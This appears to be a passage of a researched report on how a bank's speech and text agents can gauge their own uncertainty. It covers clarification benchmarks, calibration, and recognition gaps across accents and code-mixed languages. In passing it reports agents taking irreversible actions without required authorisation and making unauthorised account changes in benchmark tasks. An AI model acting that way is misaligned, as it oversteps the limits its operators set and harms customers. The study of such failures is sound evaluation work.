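On a phone call, the agent also has to notice when it has failed to hear something. *Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark separate from the PARDON system for repeating misheard words, tests this by covering the crucial part of a recording with noise. In one example, a speaker says "Boston is my favorite city". With "Boston" masked, nobody can tell which city the speaker likes, and a good listener would ask. In a control version, the noise covers a minor word, and the listener can still tell which city the speaker likes.

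The benchmark combines two scores. C is accuracy when the question is answerable. R measures the response when it isn't: a reply earns 1 for identifying what is missing and asking for it, 0.5 for a general "I don't know", and 0 for anything else. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{EAR} = \frac{2CR}{C+R}$$

A high C therefore can't make up for a low R. Huang and colleagues tested seven audio models on two sets of recordings, one of short conversations and one of longer, acoustically harder passages. Here are the scores for four of the models, out of 100.

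| Model | C, short | R, short | C, long | R, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 | 43.8 | 36.2 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8 | 14.2 | 39.5 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 | 53.5 | 5.4 |

Gemini 2.5 answered nearly every short question correctly, but its R fell from 63.0 to 11.2 on the longer recordings. Because a plain refusal earns half a point, an R of 25 could mean that a model asked a quarter of the time or merely refused half the time.

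Most models did better when the noise covered a longer stretch around the answer. That is discouraging for the bank, because a crackle at the end of "fifteen" is short and leaves a plausible number.

The results probably understate what a well-instructed agent can do today. The models tested are now old, and the prompt told them only to answer the question, without mentioning that they could ask for clarification. Having them transcribe the recording first made little consistent difference.

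In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told models to pick one of three coloured grids from a person's description, such as "Bottom left is bright pink", and to ask if they were unsure. GPT-5-mini asked in 13% of rounds. When it had to answer those same rounds without asking, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 91% across all rounds, so it tended to ask about the harder ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked in 24% of rounds, with no clear link to difficulty, and its 7B version almost never asked.

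One of the researchers then answered the 116 questions from the larger Qwen model. Only 42% of the questions concerned a relevant detail. After the answers, the model's accuracy on these rounds fell from 78% to 74%, while its confidence rose from 87% to 90%. The drop in accuracy is small enough to be chance, but a gate that used the higher confidence without adjusting it would have let more mistakes through.

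### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

An agent can hesitate because a request is vague or because the task is difficult, and a single confidence score doesn't show which. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the model report the two kinds of doubt separately at every step.

1. The model reads the goal, the latest observation and the history, and reasons about what to do.
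2. It states its *request uncertainty* u and explains it. A value of 0 means that the goal is fully specified, 0.5 that the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 that critical details are missing.
3. It proposes an action and states its *action confidence* c, the chance that the action brings the task closer to completion, again with an explanation.
4. If u is at or above a threshold, normally 0.5, the agent asks for clarification. Otherwise it carries out the action.
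5. The scores and explanations go into the history, where the model can use them at later steps.

If the customer has two brothers, the agent might report a c of 0.95, because it knows how to make a transfer, and a u of 0.5, because it doesn't know which brother she means. It would then ask her. The whole step takes one run of the model and needs no access to its internal probabilities, so the bank could use it with a closed model.

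Matsnev tested the method on an online shop and a simulated household, with five models and 100 tasks in each setting. Matsnev made half of the tasks vague by removing details such as the colour from the shop instructions, and either the object or the place to put it from the household instructions. If the agent asked about a vague task, it received the full instruction.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that concerned vague tasks) and recall (the share of vague tasks it asked about):

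$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Method | Average F1, shop | Average F1, household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One score, kept in the history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores for request and action | 0.46 | 0.68 |

Separating the scores clearly helped, but an agent that asked about every task would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. The method's F1 was lower than that in the shop and about the same in the household. GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the vague shopping tasks.

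The extra reporting also seems to interfere with the task. Across the study's five benchmarks, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with separate scores. For GPT-5.1 on simulated websites, it fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev read through tasks that failed only with separate scores and found that the model had often spent much of its reasoning on whether the goal was clear and little on what to do.

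Request uncertainty, u, measures how vague a request is, not whether the agent heard it correctly. Suppose a user with only one brother says "Transfer fifteen thousand to my brother" and the agent hears "fifty thousand". The misheard request is still complete, so u can be 0. The gate therefore needs a separate measure of whether the agent heard correctly.

### Which signals tell the agent that it is wrong

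An agent's stated confidence is a weak guide to whether it is on the right track. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, compared it with a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken. Across four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat the baseline.

The length of a task can also make a useless signal look good. In Matsnev's household tests with GPT-5.1, a score based on the product of the confidences at each step separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Random numbers in place of the confidences reached 0.92 to 0.94, because the agent took more steps when it failed. A bank that tests a signal should compare it with a count of steps.

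Lin and colleagues also found that averaging over a whole task can hide overconfidence that appears only in the later steps. Those steps may matter most for the bank, since a transfer usually comes after the lookups.

Reliable scores for single steps also don't give a reliable score for the whole task. Suppose each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, and the agent reports 0.9 each time. All ten steps are right 35% of the time if the errors are independent, but 90% of the time if they always occur together. The agent is perfectly calibrated at every step in both cases. Lin and colleagues found that real errors depend on one another, so the bank has to measure the reliability of whole tasks directly.

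In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues compared 18 ways of choosing between asking, searching and acting. They scored each choice by its success, minus penalties for cost and serious errors. Their baseline was the single option that worked best when chosen every time.

| Way of choosing | Score relative to the best single option |
|---|---|
| Their trained controller | +0.009 |
| Stated confidence, threshold adjusted for costs | +0.002 |
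| Several signals combined | +0.002 |
| Entropy of the model's output | −0.009 |
| Stated confidence, plain threshold | −0.011 |
| Always asking | −0.165 |
| Always taking the irreversible action | −0.210 |

Only the first three beat the reference, and by margins so small that they might disappear on other kinds of task. Adjusting the threshold for costs did improve stated confidence, as the cost rule predicts.

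Results with the controller, which is trained to predict the outcome of each option, also give some support for leaving the judgement to the agent. When the controller kept overriding the agent throughout a task, the benchmark's overall score fell by 0.07. It did better when it handed control back after proposing the same option two or three times in a row. With the limit set at three, the score on new kinds of task rose by 0.02 to 0.06, although for two of the three model sizes the true gain could be zero.

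Scores rose with the controller, but critical errors also became more frequent in every evaluation that reported them. A critical error in these tests was an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation. For a bank, the additional errors could outweigh the gain in completed tasks.

### Knowing and doing

An agent can judge a situation correctly and still not act on its judgement. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything useful. The agents called these results "useless" in 97–100% of their recorded judgements. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents rarely stopped searching to answer, doing so on at most 7% of questions.

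Stopping would often have led to a correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right.

Telling the agents more did not fix this. They only partly followed a stopping rule written into the prompt, and three of the smaller models did not base their decision on a running count of their own "useless" judgements even when they were shown it. A rule in the surrounding software did work, by forcing the agent to answer after five useless results in a row. For some models, the software could read the judgement from the agent's reasoning instead of asking the agent for it separately, and this worked almost as well.

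In the study, the agent judged accurately, and the software made sure that its judgement had an effect. The study is about searching, but the same division of labour applies to payments.

HERA supports the same conclusion. Its main test model, GPT-5.6 Luna, abstained on 61.7% of impossible tasks and completed 68.3% of possible ones. An instruction to abstain when appropriate raised abstention to 68.3% but cut completion to 63.3%. Luo and colleagues then repeatedly revised the software around the model in response to its failures. Among other things, the new version checks whether sources agree and whether all the constraints hold before a consequential action. With the revised software, abstention rose to 83.3% and completion to 76.7%.

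The same software raised the rate of holding back by an average of 15.3 percentage points in 19 other models, and raised GPT-6 Astra's rate from 81.7% to 91.7%. It also roughly doubled the typical cost of running a model. Many of the checks still rely on the model's judgement, but the software determines when the model has to use that judgement.

### Feeding the gate

How good would an agent's judgement have to be to replace confirmation? Take the earlier 1,000 transfers, with 50 misread requests, a cost of 100 for each wrong transfer and 1 for each question, and callers who catch 90% of the mistakes they are asked about. Let a be the share of misread requests that the agent chooses to ask about, and b the share of correctly read ones. The total cost is

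$$5{,}000 - 4{,}450a + 950b$$

Confirming everything costs 1,500. Even if the agent never asks a needless question, relying on its judgement is cheaper only when a, the rate at which it holds back when it should, is above 79%. Models averaged 59% on AgentAbstain, and at that rate the cost is at least 2,370. GPT-6 Astra reached 92% with HERA's software, and at that rate judgement would be cheaper unless the agent also asked about more than 61% of the requests it had read correctly.

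That last figure shows that agents may eventually be good enough, but it doesn't show that they are ready to handle spoken transfers. In HERA's impossible tasks, the agent could find the obstacle by looking for it. An agent that mishears "fifteen thousand" as "fifty thousand" may find nothing wrong, because the request is complete, the account exists and the balance is sufficient. The payment history would help only if fifty thousand were unusual for the customer.

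For consequential actions, then, the agent should be free to add a question, choose a more pointed one or refuse, but not to skip a confirmation that the bank requires. Just before a transfer, the software can require the agent to state any reason not to make it, and hold the money if the agent gives one. This uses what the agent knows about the payment history and the two brothers.

The agent can decide alone on actions that are easy to undo, since an occasional mistake does little harm. The bank could later let it decide alone on some transfers too, if recordings of the bank's own calls show that the agent asks about enough of the requests it misreads. The bank would have to check this separately for callers with different accents and language mixes, because an agent that reliably asks when it misreads one group may not do so with another.

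## Whether confidence still tracks errors in accented and code-mixed speech

A speech recogniser may make more mistakes when a caller has an unfamiliar accent or mixes two languages. A confidence gate can keep the agent from acting on those extra mistakes only if the recogniser's confidence drops on the requests it gets wrong.

Suppose the bank's agent misreads 20 of 100 requests from callers with an unfamiliar accent. Here are three made-up ways its confidence could respond.

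| Effect of the accent on confidence | Misread requests stopped | Correct requests stopped | Misread requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls mostly on misread requests | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 2 |
| Falls on all requests alike | 19 of 20 | 70 of 80 | 1 |
| Hardly falls | 4 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 16 |

The error rate is 20% in every row, so the bank can't use a study of error rates to work out which row describes its agent. A study of average confidence isn't enough either, because in the second row average confidence has fallen, but callers have to answer a question almost every time. Confidence also has to be higher for right readings than for wrong ones among callers with that accent.

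### How errors vary with accent and dialect

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial speech recognisers on interviews with Black and white Americans. The word error rate was almost twice as high for Black speakers, and every vendor's product showed a gap, according to *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024). The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that interprets sounds, which had been trained on too little speech by Black Americans.

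Later recognisers make fewer errors, but the gap remains. In *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) paid 593 people in the United States to record about 26,500 voice commands in their own words for the Fair-Speech dataset, then ran several recognisers on the recordings. The table shows word error rates for two of Meta's models and OpenAI's Whisper.

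| Speakers | Meta, 30,000 hours of training speech | Meta, over 2 million hours | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.2% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| White | 6.3% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| First language English | 9.5% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Other first language | 7.5% | 4.7% | 3.8% |

Meta's second model was larger and was trained on far more speech, and its gap between Black and white speakers was 0.9 points, compared with 7.9 for the first model. Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of speech, over 20 times as much as Meta's first model, but its gap was still 5.6 points, so more training data doesn't guarantee a small gap.

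Surprisingly, the last two rows show two of the three models doing better for non-native speakers than for native ones. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), an overview of the field, finds that recognisers consistently do worse for non-native speakers. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the recordings with three recognisers, comparing groups that differed in one attribute, such as age, and matched in all the others. The gaps between age groups and between men and women disappeared, but the gap between Black and white speakers remained. Among native English speakers, only Black speakers had clearly higher error rates than the other groups. A bank that checked its agent only for non-native callers would therefore miss the higher error rates for Black native speakers.

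Error rates also vary widely among non-native accents. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) tested several recognisers on people reading aloud. The average error rate was 0.7% for US English speakers and 14.3% for Vietnamese speakers. Among the non-native groups, Hindi speakers had the lowest rate, about 11 points below Vietnamese speakers. The recognisers differed most on speakers with high error rates, so the choice of recogniser matters most for those speakers.

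### What happens to the whole call

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. It measured completed tasks because word error rates don't show whether an agent gets the caller's task done. A language model played the customer through a synthetic voice, and a task counted as complete if the agent left the company's database in the right state and told the customer what was required.

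The agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with American accents and a quiet line, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, noise and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text. Ray and colleagues changed one condition at a time on the 114 retail tasks to separate the causes.

| Agent | Clean | Noise added | Accents varied | Interruptions and other turn-taking added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
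| Google | 45% | 40% | 44% | 33% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 67% | 60% | 57% |
| xAI | 48% | 46% | 30% | 52% |

The accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points, OpenAI's by 11 and Google's by only 1. On average, they lowered scores more than noise did. A bank can't assume that an agent handles accents well just because another company's agent does, or because the same agent handles noise well.

The exact sizes of the drops are less certain, because with 114 tasks, luck alone can move a score by several points. If we treat the runs as independent, xAI's drop is almost three times its standard error, and OpenAI's is less than twice. When Ray and colleagues combined the accents with noise and interruptions, xAI's agent completed 39% of the tasks, 9 points more than with the accents alone. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so part of that difference is probably chance. The agents date from December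 2025 to February 2026, and newer versions may behave differently.

A failed task isn't necessarily a wrong action, either. Two raters examined 91 failed calls and found that the main obstacle was checking the customer's identity. Agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them out, so they never got into the account. At a bank, no money would move in such a call. The scores count these calls together with calls in which the agent changed the wrong thing, so xAI's 18 points don't measure how many more wrong actions occurred.

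In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the audio model Qwen3-Omni the same tasks in text and in speech. It entered a wrong value in 32% of the spoken runs, compared with 2% of the typed ones. Typically, it chose the right tool and field but misheard the value, getting a digit of a postcode or a character of an order number wrong. The tool call then failed, and the agent often sent it again unchanged until it ran out of steps.

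In those cases a wrong order number usually matches nothing in the database, which protects the customer. The database can't catch a wrong amount, because 50,000 rupees is as valid as 15,000.

Training reduced these failures. Fan and colleagues rewarded the model for each tool call that succeeded, penalised it for each one that failed, and added a reward for completing the task. On τ-Voice, its success rate rose from 24% to 53%. It made unauthorised changes in 10% of tasks, down from 23%, and began asking callers to spell their names without being told to. But a transfer of the wrong amount still earns the reward for a successful call, and the mistake affects only the reward for completing the task.

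Speech can also affect whether an agent acts at all. In many of the failures that Laskar and colleagues collected, a model made the right decision about using a tool when the request was written but not when it was spoken.

All the callers in SpeechGym were synthetic. Negi and colleagues count 21 benchmarks that test what voice agents get done, and only 5 of them include real human speech. They suggest replaying recorded requests from real people to find out how often SpeechGym's failures occur with human callers.

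*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on harder calls. Fourteen voice systems each handled 100 utility-bill calls three times, and most calls contained three or four requests. The systems completed between 17.3% and 44.7% of the calls. xAI's Grok Voice came first, but the test had no accent condition, so its ranking doesn't show that xAI has fixed the weakness τ-Voice found.

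Background speech, unlike street noise, lowered the completion rate. Across all systems, the rate was 38.7% on a clean line, 41.4% with street noise, 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television on. Agents treated the broadcast as the caller's speech, answered it, or cancelled their own replies. A gate that checked only the recogniser's confidence could let words from the broadcast through, as it could with the brother calling out during the customer's call.

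### Two languages in one sentence

When the bank's customer says "fifteen thousand" inside a Hindi sentence, Hindi is the *matrix language*, which supplies the grammar, and English is the *embedded language*. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens*, explain why such sentences are hard to recognise. An accent can blur the two languages' sounds together, and the embedded words interrupt the word sequences the recogniser has learned. Whisper therefore does worse on mixed speech even when it handles each language well on its own.

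To compare the effects of text and accent, Liu and colleagues generated artificial English–Mandarin speech in which they could vary each separately. When they trained recognisers on it, word choice and grammar affected the results more than accent did. A recogniser that is accurate on Indian-accented English may therefore still make many errors on Hindi–English sentences.

A recogniser can also transcribe words in the wrong language. *Using heterogeneity in semi-supervised transcription hypotheses to improve code-switched speech recognition* (2021) measured this for several English–Mandarin systems. One trained on the same kind of mixed speech as the test transcribed 3.2% of the English as Mandarin. Another, whose training speech matched the test's Mandarin better than its English, did so for 60.7%. At the bank, an error like this could turn "fifteen" into a Hindi word that isn't a number.

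Vaani's penalty of 2.6 to 15.6 points for English words in Hindi speech may not hold for other language pairs, and many of them have little test data. *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Agro, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 127 papers. About 55% of them covered Mandarin–English and about 11% Hindi–English. Together with Arabic–English, these pairs made up about three quarters of the research. About 5% of the papers studied Japanese–English, but none of those used or released a dedicated set of real recordings, and most relied on synthetic data. A bank whose callers mix less-studied languages would probably have to record its own test data.

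### What studies of confidence have found

Very few studies appear to measure a recogniser's confidence separately by accent, or its calibration in code-mixed speech. Fair-Speech, τ-Voice, SpeechGym and VAmoS Part Deux report error rates or completed tasks, but not how confident the systems were. The closest evidence comes from work on noise, emotion and combining several recognisers.

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, ran a mid-sized English version of Whisper on 400 recorded sentences with added noise. The noise had the frequencies and rhythm of speech but no words. They tested each sentence at 29 noise levels, from 10 decibels quieter than the speech to 18 decibels louder. They compared Whisper's confidence in each token of the transcript with whether the token was right, and called a wrong token overconfident if its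 confidence was at least 0.7.

Errors rose steeply once the noise was louder than the speech. Confidence still fell roughly in line with accuracy until the noise was about 5 to 10 decibels louder than the speech. Across the noise levels 5 to 18 decibels above the speech, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but had high confidence.

Even in mild noise, confidence was poor at separating right tokens from wrong ones. Huo and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the share of wrong tokens accepted equalled the share of right tokens rejected. That share, called the *equal error rate*, was about 25%. In a batch of 1,000 tokens with 100 errors, this threshold would accept about 25 errors and reject about 225 correct tokens.

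They then built a correction with two small networks. The first flags tokens that are likely to be overconfident, using a summary of the sound and Whisper's probabilities for competing tokens. The second sets a temperature above 1 for each flagged token, so the correction can only lower confidence. All other tokens keep their original scores.

| In heavy noise | Before correction | After correction |
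|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.086 | 0.036 |
| Wrong tokens with high confidence | 11.1% | 6.6% |
| Equal error rate | 28.8% | 27.8% |

Like Platt scaling, the correction improved calibration but did little to improve how words were ranked by confidence. With its threshold reset, a gate would therefore stop almost the same mix of right and wrong words as before.

These results can't replace a test of accents. Noise hides part of the sound, which can leave several words about equally likely. A word spoken in an unfamiliar accent can be clear but resemble a different word in the training recordings. If the customer's "fifteen" sounds like most other speakers' "fifty", the recogniser could give "fifty" a confidence of 0.95 even with no background noise. Or her accent could make every word seem unusual and lower the confidence of all of them. The effect on confidence may differ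 between recognisers, as the effect on completed tasks did in τ-Voice.

*ASR and Emotional Speech* (2023) is closer to the question in one respect, because it compares confidence across different ways of speaking. Recognition was best for angry speech and worst for happy speech, and average confidence was lower where error rates were higher. Confidence can therefore fall when a different way of speaking causes more errors. But confidence also depended on the recogniser and the length of the utterance. Calibrating one of the recognisers brought the scores of right and wrong words closer together, so a lower average can come with scores that separate them less well.

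The study of English–Mandarin recognisers offers some indirect evidence for code-mixed speech. Its method runs several recognisers on the same speech and uses their confidence to choose between them. Some of the recognisers tend to produce too much English and others too much Mandarin. Choosing this way reduced the number of words in the wrong language, so confidence must have carried some information about which recogniser was right. But a gate has to decide whether the chosen transcript is good enough to act on, and the transcript with the highest confidence can still be wrong.

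### Calibration by group

A bank that wants its scores to mean the same for everyone needs *calibration by group*. For every confidence level s and every group of callers g, this requires

$$P(\text{reading is right} \mid \text{confidence} = s,\ \text{group} = g) = s$$

So about 90% of the readings given a confidence of 0.9 should be right both among callers who mix Hindi and English and among callers who speak only Hindi. Good calibration over all callers doesn't ensure this, as the earlier example of Hindi speakers who mix in English showed.

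*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, formalises seven definitions of fairness for speech systems, but calibration by group is not one of them. The closest for an agent that acts only when confident is probably *equalised odds*, which would require the agent to act on the same share of misread requests in every group, and on the same share of correctly read ones.

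Equalised odds is useful, but it doesn't equalise the risk that a transfer is wrong. Suppose the agent misreads 10 of 100 requests in one group and 30 of 100 in another. In both groups it acts on 20% of the misread requests and 90% of the correct ones, so equalised odds holds. In the first group, 2 of its 83 transfers are wrong, or 2.4%. In the second, 6 of 69 are wrong, or 8.7%.

Another definition in the survey compares groups under the same disturbance, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the same noise or distortion can harm recognition more for some groups than for others. The bank could test confidence the same way, by adding the same noise to recordings from each group and checking calibration again. An agent that is well calibrated for an accent on a quiet line might be badly overconfident for that accent in a busy street.

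### What else differs between groups

Accent may not be the only reason a recogniser does worse for one group of speakers. In the 2020 study, the interviews with Black and white speakers came from different collections, so differences in the recordings could also have affected the error rates. Koenecke and colleagues matched the groups by age and gender and measured how complex their language was. They also found that error rates for Black speakers from Rochester were similar to those for white speakers, so race alone didn't explain the gap.

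The Fair-Speech results make it less likely that differences in the recordings explain the whole gap. The speakers all answered the same kinds of prompts, and the gap remained after Herron and colleagues removed the noisier recordings. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) takes a similar precaution by comparing groups only within a dataset, because differences between datasets may affect the results more than differences between groups of speakers.

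Whether to remove such differences depends on what the bank wants to know. Herron and colleagues note that low-income speakers in Fair-Speech were more likely to have poor recording conditions. If low-income customers also call from noisier places or on older phones, a test with clean recordings would show how well the recogniser handles their speech, but not how well the agent will serve them. The phone network can add to the problem. Lin and colleagues report that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's.

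Broad labels can hide large differences between speakers. In a dataset of voice commands from the speaker company Sonos, the group "Asian" includes non-native speakers from both South and East Asia. In the test of non-native English, the error rate was about 3% for Hindi speakers and about 14% for Vietnamese speakers. An equal mix of the two would average between 8% and 9%, which is far from either group's rate. A confidence score could look well calibrated for "Asian" speakers overall while being too low for one of these groups and too high for the other.

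Synthetic accents have their own problems. τ-Voice used only seven synthetic characters, who differed in voice, speaking style and rhythm as well as accent, so any of these differences could have affected the results. Ray and colleagues call their findings on accents "indicative rather than definitive". Lin and colleagues add that software for changing a speaker's voice leaves traces in the sound, so a recogniser may be reacting to those traces instead of the accent. But Herron and colleagues point out that synthetic speech can produce two recordings that are identical except for one property, which real people can't do. A bank could use synthetic voices to look for problems cheaply, then check what it finds with real callers.

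### How many speakers a test needs

Some people are harder to recognise than others with the same accent, and a few of them can distort the result for a small group. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) separates the two effects. It models the expected number of errors λ when a person says N words as

$$\lambda = N \cdot e^{\mu + r}$$

where μ is the effect of the group and r is the effect of the individual speaker. In simulations with no true difference between the groups, this method coped better with differences between individuals than the usual comparison of error rates.

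The choice of method can change the estimated gap between groups. In Fair-Speech, the raw error rate for Meta's larger model was about 1.2 times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. Veliche and colleagues used this method on the same model and estimated that the error rate was about twice as high.

Herron and colleagues also give a formula for the number of speakers n that a test needs in each group:

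$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

δ is the difference in error rate that the test should detect, and σ is the standard deviation between speakers. The two z values depend on how sure the tester wants to be of avoiding a false alarm and of detecting a real difference. With typical settings and a σ of 15 points, a test needs about 35 speakers per group to detect a difference of 10 points, and about 141 to detect a difference of 5 points.

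Recording more calls from the same people helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the differences between them. The same limit applies to the guarantee from selective classification, which required 299 transfers without an error. If all 299 came from ten customers, they would be weak evidence about other people with the same accent.

The bank also has to find out which requests its agent read correctly, and it can't rely on callers to report mistakes. In VAmoS Part Deux, simulated callers believed they had got what they wanted in 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those calls had failed. A caller might hear "your payment is recorded" but be unable to see whether the agent recorded the right amount. Meyer and colleagues chose these calls to be difficult, so the share is probably lower in ordinary service. Still, a bank that counted every call without a complaint as correct would make its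 agent look better calibrated than it is. Someone has to compare the recordings with what the agent did, and for code-mixed calls that person has to understand both languages.

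## Whether confidence still tracks errors in code-mixed and non-English text

An agent can recognise every word of a request and still misread it. Suppose the bank's customer types "Kal wali payment cancel kar do". The Hindi word "kal" means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", so she may mean yesterday's payment or one scheduled for tomorrow. A text chat has no speech recogniser, so the gate has to rely on the language model's confidence in its own reading. That confidence has to be lower when the reading is wrong, in Hindi and Hinglish as well as in English.

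### Sorting messages in twelve languages

*PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) tests how well small models send customers' messages to the right department (billing, technical or other). The test has 322 messages in 12 languages, each in its usual script. Another 156 are in Hinglish (Hindi and English), Spanglish (Spanish and English) or Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters and digits, mixed with English). The models are *decision models*, which give a probability to each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text.

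Khan and K S compared an English-based model with a multilingual one from the same family, before and after training them on examples of the task.

| Messages | English-based | Multilingual | English-based, trained on the task | Multilingual, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinglish (58) | 74% | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| Spanglish (47) | 94% | 87% | 100% | 98% |
| Arabizi (51) | 88% | 73% | 100% | 98% |
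| All mixed messages (156) | 85% | 79% | 96% | 96% |
| Twelve languages, unmixed (322) | 61% | 77% | 74% | 97% |

Before this training, the multilingual model was 16 points ahead on unmixed messages, but the English-based model was 5 points ahead on mixed ones. This reversal may be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would turn up about 13% of the time even if the two models were equally good at mixed messages. The English-based model's lead also came entirely from Spanglish and Arabizi, and the multilingual model did better on Hinglish.

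A model may score well on mixed messages without understanding both languages. After training, the English-based model got 96% of mixed messages right but only 74% of unmixed ones. An English word such as "refund" in a Hinglish sentence may be enough to identify the department.

Khan and K S give confidence figures only for the unmixed messages.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Errors with confidence of at least 0.9 |
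|---|---|---|---|
| English-based | 61.2% | 0.058 | 0 of 125 |
| English-based, trained on the task | 73.6% | 0.166 | 36 of 85 |
| Multilingual | 77.3% | 0.078 | 17 of 73 |
| Multilingual, trained on the task | 96.6% | 0.011 | 6 of 11 |

Training made the English-based model more accurate, but more of its errors would have passed a confidence gate. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would have stopped all 125 of the original model's errors, though probably many correct answers too. After training, the same gate would have let 36 errors through. The best model made few errors, but more than half of them were made with high confidence.

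These figures can't be assumed to hold for Hinglish. Even confidence scores for the mixed messages would have shown little, because the best model made only six errors on them. A language model wrote all the messages and their labels. A second language model agreed with 97.2% of the labels for the unmixed messages, but no native speaker checked the texts. Khan and K S warn that the messages contain too few typos, dialect words and words that mix scripts, all of which appear in real customers' messages.

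### When accuracy falls faster than confidence

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared the confidence of 25 decision models in English and 13 other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average but confidence by only 1.8. Confidence also became slightly worse at ranking correct decisions above incorrect ones. Its average AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.867, and in Tamil it fell from 0.895 to 0.853.

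These changes are small, but a threshold of 0.97 allows an error rate of only 3%, so even a gap of under two points could matter. Fitting temperature scaling separately to each language cut the calibration error from 0.041 to 0.029. The temperature fitted to English overcorrected in the other languages, leaving the models 2.1 points underconfident, so the bank would need labelled examples in each language.

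Older general-purpose models did much worse. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight model families on multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages. Four of those families are shown below.

| Model | Calibration error, English | Calibration error, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
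| Aya | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages, was almost as well calibrated in other languages as in English. But its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 9 points lower outside English, and all eight model families did worse on this measure. A bank that checked only calibration would miss this problem, and recalibration would do little to fix it.

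Models with similar calibration error can also err in opposite directions. LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, so an agent built on it would ask customers needless questions. Aya was overconfident in every language, so an agent built on it would act on more of its mistakes.

One cause may be *instruction tuning*, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that tuning on languages with plenty of data also raised confidence in languages with little data, where accuracy barely improved. Label smoothing, which trains the model to put slightly less than full probability on the labelled answer, reduced the problem without needing examples from the languages with little data.

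Multilingual data can improve calibration, but perhaps not fix it completely. According to *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), earlier work found that calibration examples in several languages only partly reduced errors outside English.

### Taking confidence from earlier layers

Zhou and colleagues also looked for a better confidence score inside the model. As in MICE, they read each layer as if it were the last and recorded the probability it gave to the model's final answer.

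Calibration improved up to the last layer in English, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these earlier layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, while the last layer adapts it to output that is mostly English.

Their method, LACE, uses labelled examples to find the layers that are better calibrated than the last one in each language, then averages the confidence from those layers:

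$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{\ell \in G_k} p_\ell(\hat y \mid x)$$

Here ŷ is the model's answer to the input x, p is the probability that layer ℓ gives ŷ, and G is the set of layers chosen for language k. For LLaMA3, the method cut the average calibration error from 0.22 to 0.06 and raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. For Aya, it halved the calibration error but left the AUROC unchanged at 0.68. The method can improve the ranking, which rescaling rarely does, but the bank would have to check this for its own model.

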